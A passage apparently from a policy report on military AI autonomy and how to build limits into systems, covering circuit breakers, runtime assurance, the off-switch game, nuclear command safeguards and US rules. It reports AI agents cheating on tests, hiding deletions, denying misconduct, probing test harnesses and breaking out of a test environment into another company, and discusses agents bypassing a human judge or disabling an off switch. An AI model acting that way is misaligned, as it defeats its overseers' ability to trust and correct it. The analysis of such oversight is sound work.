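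The delegation rule illustrates how that threshold might rise as mistakes become more serious. If humans err 1% of the time and delay causes a loss of 5, a machine would have to be right 94% of the time when a mistake causes a loss of 100, 98.5% when the loss is 1,000 and 98.95% when it is 10,000. Somebody would have to measure these rates independently, because Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident.

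In Zeltser's scheme for security teams, an agent earns more autonomy through its record, loses it after mistakes, and has to earn it again when its developers change the model significantly. Each permission also expires on a set date. This works well for decisions that come up often but helps little with those that have no record, for which a careful grader would probably refuse permission anyway. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) accepts this and has accountable people settle in advance which decisions a machine may never make, while the machine's remaining authority narrows as the evidence gets thinner. In practice, the first two positions can overlap a good deal.

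The third position is that armed forces should use autonomy wherever it gives them an advantage. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as writing in a memo to commanders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy memo from the Department of War (2026) applies this view by giving its leading projects six months to produce a first demonstration with users, and every service and command 30 days to name at least three projects that will follow them.

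The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes another strategy that makes the same trade-off for warships and Marine units. The strategy calls for language models and agents that keep working when the enemy jams communications, and for an "AI War Council" that would approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance.

The strongest argument for this position is about the harm done by delay. In the retaliation case, delegation becomes the better choice once the harm from waiting is more than 400 instead of 5. Someone who expects a war with an equally automated enemy, in which the slower side loses, may well believe the harm is that large. But Hegseth's argument is about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, not how quickly they make each decision. A navy can install a planning tool this month and still take a week to decide whether to attack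 another country. The United States has also said that a person will stay in the loop for nuclear decisions, so even this position has an exception.

Supporters of the three positions therefore disagree partly about facts, including how often slower forces lose, whether tests can reveal a system's errors before it is used in war, and whether rivals would match restraint or exploit it. They also disagree about how officials would behave in a crisis. A supporter of graded autonomy has to believe that officials will respect a threshold even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, which a supporter of a ban usually doubts. Evidence from exercises and incident records could settle some of these disagreements.

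No amount of evidence would settle other disagreements. Suppose everyone knew that a machine would start half as many unjustified wars as cabinets do. Someone who cares only about results would have to seriously consider using the machine, and might think it monstrous to refuse. Someone who shares Erskine's view could still refuse, because the citizens sent to fight the remaining wars could hold nobody to account for starting them.

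## How can limits be built into a system?

A limit on what a machine may do alone means little until engineers and officers build something to enforce it. They can restrict the machine's permissions, make it wait, let a simpler machine overrule it, or try to shape its aims. Most of these safeguards take time, and each misses some kinds of failure.

### Limits on authority

The simplest limit is a fixed list of permitted actions. A network-defence agent might be allowed only to disconnect a computer, reset a password and copy a log. If it tries to break into a server abroad, a separate program blocks it, however good the agent's reasons are. Checking the list takes a fraction of a second, so the limit barely slows the agent. The drawback is that the agent can't take a useful action that nobody thought to allow.

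A list of permitted actions has to be enforced outside the agent. If it appears only in the agent's instructions, it depends on the agent to interpret and follow it. Even a well-enforced list can fail, because a permitted action can do great harm to the wrong target. For example, permission to disconnect computers covers both a clerk's laptop and an air-defence display.

Bounds on place, time and target deal with part of that problem. An uncrewed boat guarding a port might be allowed to fire only inside a marked area of sea, only during an alert, and only at objects moving faster than any ship. These bounds depend on the boat's sensors. In June 2017, satellite navigation on about 20 ships in the Black Sea showed them at an airport, probably because somebody was broadcasting false signals. A boat misled in this way could leave its permitted area while its records showed it inside, so it needs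 a second way to check its position, such as comparing the coastline on its radar with a chart.

Permission can also expire. If the boat's authority to fire lasts six hours, an officer has to decide four times a day whether the danger still justifies it. If a ceasefire begins and no one remembers to revoke the boat's authority, it still ends within six hours. Some land mines have a similar limit, a battery that runs down and leaves the mine unable to detonate. Expiry fails as a limit when officers renew permission out of habit, and too short a period can leave a ship unable to fire in the middle of a fight.

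Engineers also have to choose what a system does when it loses contact with its operators. A safe default is usually the least violent action available, such as flying home. The Soviet Perimeter system instead treated silence as a reason to transfer launch authority. A peaceful default lets an enemy send a drone away simply by jamming its link, so the default can differ by task. A ship that loses contact could keep shooting down missiles but stop firing at anything with people aboard.

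In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) propose limiting each AI agent across Brazil's armed forces to the access its work requires. An administrative agent could search and combine supply and maintenance records fairly freely. An agent advising on strategy would see high-level intelligence but could only write analyses. Agents working with a ship's or aircraft's live sensors could raise alerts and make suggestions, but people would control every action affecting a weapon.

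That last rule would prohibit automatic missile defence. The design also lets agents only suggest containing a cyberattack, though there is a strong case for letting software do it alone. But it rightly requires that an agent with wide access to information have narrow authority to act. An agent that reads every intelligence file and can also send orders could turn one mistaken conclusion into an attack.

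### Approval gates, delays and circuit breakers

An approval gate holds an action until a designated person releases it. It addresses errors that a person could recognise, and how much it delays action depends on how many people are available to review. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that, according to Project Maven, the programme has accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a day. If a proper check takes ten minutes, that pace needs about 70 people each working a 12-hour shift. Seven people could check only about a tenth of the targets, so the rest would be delayed or approved without a proper check.

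Braga and colleagues suggest measuring this cost in a simulated exercise by recording how long approvals take and how often people overrule the agent. They would also count how many recommendations come with a complete chain of evidence back to their sources. The overrule rate is hard to interpret by itself, because a low rate could mean that the agent gives good advice or that officers aren't paying attention.

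The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants a readable explanation of each AI recommendation before anyone can act on it, and an auditable record of every military use of AI. An explanation alone is weak protection because a language model can write a persuasive one for a false conclusion. If a recommendation relies on a photograph, for example, a link to the dated original lets an officer check the evidence directly.

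A forced delay requires a set period to pass before an action takes effect, even if nobody has noticed a problem. Suppose that investigators of cyberattacks first blame the wrong state in 10% of cases, and that new evidence exposes half of the remaining mistakes each day. If a government must wait three days before retaliating, and cancels when a mistake is found, only about 1.4% of its retaliations hit the wrong state. A delay this long suits retaliation but would make missile defence useless. It fails if leaders can waive it whenever they feel urgency, because that is when they are most likely to be wrong.

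A circuit breaker is software that counts an agent's actions, or measures how far events have departed from normal, and halts everything when that number passes a threshold. It doesn't restrict the system until something unusual happens. In the example of the two navies whose systems each answer an attack with one 10% stronger, a breaker that trips when the exchange reaches twice its original intensity would stop it after eight replies. At ten seconds a reply, the exchange would end after 80 seconds, probably before either government had heard about it.

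A circuit breaker's threshold is hard to set because a high one trips too late, while a low one halts the system on busy but ordinary days. An enemy can also trip a low threshold on purpose by creating odd events just before an attack. If only one side has a breaker, that side is exposed when it trips, so the breaker should stop the system's own attacks and leave its defences running.

People may also behave worse if they expect a halt. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices reached both limits that day and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that night. Many traders had apparently rushed to sell before the halt. A commander who expected a circuit breaker to cut off the guns might likewise fire sooner.

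### A simple controller that can take over

For machines that move, engineers have a more refined method called runtime assurance. Its most common version is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee is safe, a simple controller designed for dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them. The high-performance controller can be a neural network that no one fully understands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to restrict the learned controller's authority to conditions in which its safety assumptions still hold, rather than to verify the controller.

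Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, works on this principle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its backup as a predefined manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in 2014, and it has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the forbidden state. Suppose an aircraft is losing 150 metres of height a second, recovery takes 600 metres, and the monitor checks ten times a second. If the aircraft is at 610 metres and the monitor waits for the next check, the aircraft will have fallen to 595 metres, which is too low to recover. The monitor therefore has to take over at any height below 615 metres. In general, it should allow the complex controller's next command only if the backup could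 still keep the aircraft safe afterwards.

The monitor adds very little delay because it only does a short calculation. But a cautious monitor reduces performance by interrupting flying that would have been safe, which matters in a dogfight at low level. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, point out that in the traditional design the backup keeps control forever once it takes over. Their version can hand control back, and it retrains the neural network so that fewer takeovers are necessary. They tested it on several systems, including a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and an artificial pancreas.

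A backup controller can be checked for safety during operation instead of being proven safe in advance, as *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* shows (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021). In its simulations, neural networks steering groups of F-16s occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

Such a proof holds only if the model of the aircraft and the readings from its sensors are good enough. As with warning sensors, a second copy of the same equipment adds little protection against faults that both copies share. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that these can include design mistakes.

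A monitor that took over whenever an AI agent was about to escalate a conflict would be very useful, but it would need three things that the rule "do not escalate" doesn't provide.

| What the monitor needs | "Do not hit the ground" | "Do not escalate" |
|---|---|---|
| A line it can measure | Height above the terrain | What the rival government will make of an act |
| A way to predict crossing it | The physics of flight | A theory of the rival's next decision |
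| A fallback that is safe | Roll upright and climb | None that always works, since a retreat may invite an attack |

Designers can replace the vague rule with measurable ones, such as "do not fire within 20 kilometres of the coast" or "do not attack the radars on this list". In the hypothetical campaign against Kaliningrad, such a list could protect the radars that serve Russia's nuclear forces, if NATO knew which ones they were. But an agent could obey every rule and still alarm Moscow by doing something the rules don't cover, such as gathering its drones outside a submarine base. Runtime assurance therefore works well for limiting where a weapon goes and what it hits, but poorly for limiting how a conflict escalates.

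### An agent with a reason to defer

All these guardrails restrain the agent from outside. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would want to let a person stop it. An agent with a goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. The paper quotes Stuart Russell, one of its co-authors: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

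In the game, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

For example, the robot might be a cyber-defence agent that could disable a foreign server. There is a 90% chance that the server belongs to an attacker, in which case disabling it is worth +10, and a 10% chance that it runs a hospital, in which case disabling it is worth −200. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the judge would allow the action only if the server belonged to the attacker.

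Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot useful information, because a rational human presses the switch only if the action would be harmful. Deferring therefore serves the robot's own goal, so nobody has to program it to obey.

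The value of deferring depends heavily on the judge. If the judge allows a good action with probability *a* and a harmful one with probability *b*, that value is 9*a* − 20*b* in this example.

| Judge | Allows a good action | Allows a harmful action | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 9 |
| Careful but fallible | 95% | 20% | 4.55 |
| Hurried | 100% | 59% | −2.8 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | −11 |
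| Misinformed | 60% | 90% | −12.6 |

The hurried judge, like the officer in the earlier example, stops 41% of harmful actions. At that rate, the agent does better by switching itself off than by deferring to the judge. A judge who allows every good action has to stop at least 55% of the harmful ones to be worth asking. The misinformed judge, perhaps working from an intelligence file that an enemy has tampered with, leads to more harm than having no judge.

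An agent that switches itself off is useless but safe. The danger is greater when acting looks good on average. If the harm to the hospital were −50 instead of −200, acting at once would have an expected value of 4. Deferring to a judge who allowed 70% of good actions and 59% of harmful ones would have an expected value of 3.35, so an agent maximizing expected value would bypass the judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, as when a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool doesn't give the toddler an off switch. By the same reasoning, a military agent could bypass a tired duty officer.

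Overconfidence has a similar effect. If the agent puts the chance that the target is a hospital at 1 in 1,000, acting at once seems to be worth 9.79 and deferring to a perfect judge 9.99. If the judge wrongly refused only 3% of good actions, deferring would be worth less than acting at once. So an agent has to estimate accurately how often it is wrong, which is difficult in war because an enemy is trying to make it wrong.

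Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty reduces the value the agent can produce, and more sharply when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the agent's uncertainty as needing a fine balance. Deferring also takes time, and in the original example, waiting for even a perfect judge would not be worthwhile if the delay reduced the payoff by more than 9.

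The game also leaves out other sources of information. If the agent could learn about the server some other way, it might disable its off switch, investigate, and decide for itself. For a weapon, it may be safer to make the stop command work whatever the agent concludes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. The agent should neither block the stop command nor cause it, and should do its job properly until the command comes.

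Both approaches assume that designers can choose an agent's goal. Designers can write a goal into a small mathematical model, but developers of language models can only train a model towards a goal and then test the result.

### Rules trained into models

A company can write down how its models should behave, grade their answers against those rules, and train the models to give answers that comply. This adds almost no delay when the model is in use. It can also cover cases that nobody listed in advance. Unlike a flight monitor, a model can at least try to interpret a rule like "do not escalate".

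Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft concentrates on keeping people in control and should guide the company's models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft bans certain actions, and the company has asked for comments on it (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026). It also requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

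That last rule is right for a military agent, which should report failure if it can't destroy a target within its limits. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how well its models would follow it. Tests of other companies' models show how much compliance varies.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

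In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rates for other companies' models were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Models from the same company can differ widely, so a ministry that buys from a careful company may still get a model that cheats often.

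Even the best rate, 0.8% a task, is high for an agent with dangerous permissions, because an agent that did 100 independent tasks would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. The rate in military work could be higher or lower, since Gray Swan didn't test weapons or intelligence analysis. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about settings with higher stakes. But models might take more care when the stakes are obvious.

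Two other findings support the pessimistic reading. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. It also reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. If an intelligence service's AI agent broke into a foreign ministry in the same way, it could cause a diplomatic crisis.

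A developer can't always find out what happened by asking the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

Explicit instructions help limit a system's behaviour, but not reliably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With no warning, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. When the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. But cheating rose in four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the system that ran the test. Banning one kind of shortcut had partly led models to another,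 and the cautious prompts that reduce escalation in wargames could do the same.

Trained rules are still worth having because they stop many bad actions before any other guardrail has to. But a rule that a model follows 99% of the time shouldn't be the only limit on its use of a weapon. The fixed list, the expiry date and the flight monitor work whether or not the model follows its rules.

### Safeguards borrowed from nuclear command

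An agent that follows every order can still be dangerous if an order is false or criminal. Nuclear states have long faced this problem because a few people control an enormous force. Torges draws on these states' experience to propose three safeguards for armed forces in which a few points of control direct many machines.

Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Headquarters marks each order with a code that only it can produce, and the receiving machine ignores any order whose code is wrong. Checking the code takes a fraction of a second.

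Nuclear weapons have a physical version of this safeguard, a lock called a permissive action link, which keeps a weapon unusable until somebody enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, after a congressional committee found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs guarded by little more than a lone sentry. A munition on a drone could have a similar lock that opened only with a short-lived code from headquarters. The drone's software could then not arm the munition on its own, whatever errors it made.

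However, US doctrine requires nuclear command to be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring (Shanahan), and a lock that improves security can delay a legitimate order or stop it arriving. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force had for years effectively disabled the locks on its Minuteman missiles by setting the codes to eight zeros, so that nothing would hold up a launch. The Air Force denied this.

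A language-model agent also has to distinguish orders from the other text it reads, because a captured document might contain a sentence that looks like a command. Braga and colleagues want every instruction to trace back to an authenticated source in the chain of command, and want material from less trustworthy sources to be unable to change what an agent does. Authentication can't protect against a stolen code or a genuine commander who gives a terrible order.

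The second safeguard, containment, limits the damage from any one compromised point of control, but makes small losses more likely. If a force has 1,000 drones under one controller, and that controller has a 2% chance of being hacked each year, there is a 2% chance each year of losing all 1,000. If 20 such controllers run 50 drones each, and their chances of being hacked are independent, the chance that at least one is hacked rises to 33%. The average loss is 20 drones a year in both cases, but with 20 controllers the chance of losing even half the force in a single year is far below one in a billion.

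Dividing control among separate controllers helps only if they fail independently, so Torges's safeguard includes avoiding a vulnerability that they all share. But using different software for different units costs money, and separate controllers take longer to agree on a joint attack. An armed force that values speed therefore has reasons to merge them again.

The third safeguard, soundness of command, checks the orders. It requires more than one party to approve committing the force, or lets subordinates refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

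The most familiar built-in limit is the two-person rule. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally two of a squadron's five centres must also send the command before the missiles respond. If each officer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without orders, and the chances were independent, the chance that both would try would be one in a million. Two copies of one AI model wouldn't give this protection because their failures wouldn't be independent. A person and a machine, or two models from different developers, would be a better pair.

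The two-key rule for launch officers doesn't constrain the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. In 1974, in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, defence secretary James Schlesinger reportedly improvised a check by telling commanders to consult senior officials before obeying an unusual order from the White House. The instruction had doubtful legal force, and nobody had to test it.

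Torges explains that the third safeguard, a check on orders from the top, is rare because it restricts the commander, who usually has to agree to it. Commanders want authentication and containment, by contrast, because these protect their control. A commander can also give respectable reasons for refusing a check, above all that a second signature takes time and that an enemy could block any response by killing whoever has to sign.

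Letting any two officials from a larger group authorize action would partly answer that objection. If two particular officials must agree and each is reachable 90% of the time, they can act together 81% of the time. If any two of five officials are enough, a pair is available more than 99.9% of the time. But there are then ten pairs who could conspire instead of one. If each official has a 1% chance of being willing to misuse the force, the chance that two of them are rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. A state has to choose between the risk of being unable to act and the risk of misuse. The case for a strict rule is strong when the decision is whether to start a war, because there is usually time to find a second official.

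Refusal by machines is harder to design, because an agent that could reject any order it thought unwise would be making strategic decisions itself. The grounds for refusal have to be narrow enough to write down and test in advance, such as an order to attack the country's own parliament. The commander they restrain must not be able to rewrite them, or he or she could remove the safeguard before giving such an order.

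### Fail-safe reviews

Every guardrail above can stop working without anyone noticing. An officer can add an exception to a list, or a software update can connect two networks that used to be separate. A fail-safe review is a way to find such weaknesses before a crisis.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that people can test them adequately. Few people are equipped to notice the problem, because those who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations,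 and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

A promise to keep a person in charge of launching nuclear weapons doesn't remove the need for a review. In interviews with 32 experts, NTI (2025) heard the concern that AI could make that person's information less reliable.

A serious review would have to start well outside the launch system. Reviewers could trace every route by which an AI system's output reaches a warning centre or a president's briefing. They could then plant a false report at the start of a route to see who catches it, or cut a communications link to see whether the equipment falls back to its safe default.

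Guardrails should also be tested together. A drone that flies home when it loses contact is safe by itself, and so is a circuit breaker that cuts communications after unusual events. Combined, they could let an enemy send a whole squadron home by creating enough confusion to trip the circuit breaker.

Armed forces already have testing rules to build on. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* quotes a standard that requires rigorous verification of hardware and software and realistic operational tests, whether the system is a simple algorithm or a neural network. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want buyers to demand evidence that a decision-support system is reliable and that people can monitor it. These tests mostly examine one product before it is used, while a fail-safe review examines the behavior of many products after people have connected them.

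A review takes up no time in a crisis, but it covers a system only as it was on the day of the inspection. If reviewers come every five years and the supplier replaces the model every six months, nine of every ten versions will go into service without a review. A major update to a model, or a new connection between systems, should therefore trigger at least a partial review. Reviewers also need access to secret systems and the independence to report bad news, and the officials who can grant both are often the ones who approved the systems.

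## What limits have states and companies accepted, and can rivals check them?

Engineers can build a limit into a system, but someone with authority has to require it, and a rival has to believe it exists. The United States has published detailed rules on autonomous weapons, which are a good example of how much a written limit covers.

### The American directive

The United States adopted what War on the Rocks calls the world's first policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it as Directive 3000.09 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that a weapon's commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

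This wording doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. An officer might exercise enough judgement just by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. In the War on the Rocks article, a former Pentagon official whose office revised the directive recalls that advocacy groups suspected the Pentagon of hoarding killer robots, while many people inside it thought the policy prohibited them.

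The directive requires testing and a senior review. Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before units receive it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. A substantial change to its algorithm or set of targets requires a new review.

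The review has wide exceptions. It doesn't apply to weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, or to supervised weapons that defend ships, bases or uncrewed vehicles by firing at objects rather than people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive most of it for urgent military need. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it since.

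The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers, according to the section reproduced in *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. An earlier act requires a yearly report to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

The directive applies only to weapons, so it doesn't cover most strategic decisions. It excludes mines, unarmed vehicles and autonomous cyber capabilities. Of the four test decisions, it clearly covers only shooting down a missile, and even there a supervised defensive gun doesn't need the senior review. It doesn't cover software that disconnects a computer or breaks into a foreign server, or a language model that advises a president. It also doesn't seem to cover Maven, which helps choose targets but doesn't fire at them.

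CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that links sensors to weapons should itself be treated as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that updating the Pentagon's definitions would be enough, but that people can't currently agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### The order to rewrite it

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but as of early December no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 wording is still the best available guide. Annual reviews will help the rules keep up with the technology, but they also mean a rival can't count on any particular wording for long.

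The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That definition covers a person who can stop an attack in progress and, arguably, one who reads the log the next morning and changes a setting.

A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

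The Pentagon is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command to use these weapons. Hegseth announced the plans on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets targets for the command to start operating by 1 October 2027 and for the president to receive a nominee to lead it by 7 January. A new combatant command needs an act of Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass one. The memo's mission statement is about building cheap uncrewed forces quickly and doesn't mention human judgement, though the directive would still apply to the command's weapons.

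Congress may turn parts of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The act would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and specify some of what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

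These provisions would be an improvement, because a defence secretary can replace a directive but only Congress can change a statute. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology, and the Senate Armed Services Committee would permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The bill gives more work to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would survive.

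### American rules on nuclear launch

US law does little to limit AI's role in nuclear launch. Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act sets out a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons, as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives the section's title as a "Sense of Congress", a label Congress normally uses for opinions that aren't enforceable. The section protects the human role in carrying out a president's decision, but it wouldn't stop an AI system from persuading the president to use nuclear weapons.

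The Senate committee's draft would go further by prohibiting the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It omits the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

The Biden administration's 2022 statement of US nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review, made a broader commitment to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Including "informing" matters because AI is most likely to influence that decision through warnings and advice. A 2024 framework for national security agencies, issued as a companion to a presidential memorandum, repeated this limit.

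NSPM-11 rescinds that memorandum "and associated guidance", which seems to include the framework. NSPM-11 also orders a classified annex, so a secret replacement limit may exist. Even if a secret limit restrains American officials, it can't reassure Russia or China.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can limit military use through contracts and the way they train their models. In 2018, after employee protests, Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven. By 2026, the Pentagon's AI platform offered Google's Gemini. A company can drop a limit it adopted on its own, as Microsoft could with its draft code of conduct.

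Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude ran on secure military networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. Liang reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to remove both restrictions, and the company refused.

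On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) adds that Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it.

Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. It supported many other military uses and didn't permanently rule out autonomous weapons. Its position is strongest on reliability, because a developer may know more than a buyer about how its model fails.

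The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. It said it had no interest in using Claude for either purpose. Its argument also has a practical side, since commanders can't plan around software whose maker might object during a war.

The Pentagon has the stronger argument about who should set the rules. But an "any lawful use" standard is only as strict as the law, and no US law requires a person to approve each attack. Anthropic's contract contained one of the few explicit limits on fully autonomous weapons, and removing it would have left a directive that was vaguer and about to change.

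A federal judge blocked the supply-chain designation in March 2026, but the ruling was interim and didn't settle the dispute. Even a final victory for Anthropic wouldn't necessarily restore its contract, because NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions lasting up to a year. One of those policies is that no company may be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or to modify it significantly without the government's approval. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people see the contract clause as a response to the Anthropic dispute, and that the memorandum makes the chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for AI.

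The Pentagon also has other suppliers. According to court filings from June, it used a version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, within Maven during the war with Iran. One company's refusal therefore has little effect unless its competitors refuse too, and each competitor can gain a contract by agreeing.

### What nuclear states have promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea have not. The seven states' promises are not set out in a common text or a treaty.

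In the best-known statement, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked this position to the provision that became section 1638. Experts from the two countries made a joint proposal in September 2026, but it binds neither government.

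The 2024 statement doesn't define control and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would allow AI to sort warnings, draft targeting plans or recommend a response. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission of analysing large streams of data. This use doesn't violate the statement, but it means AI already affects what people see before they decide.

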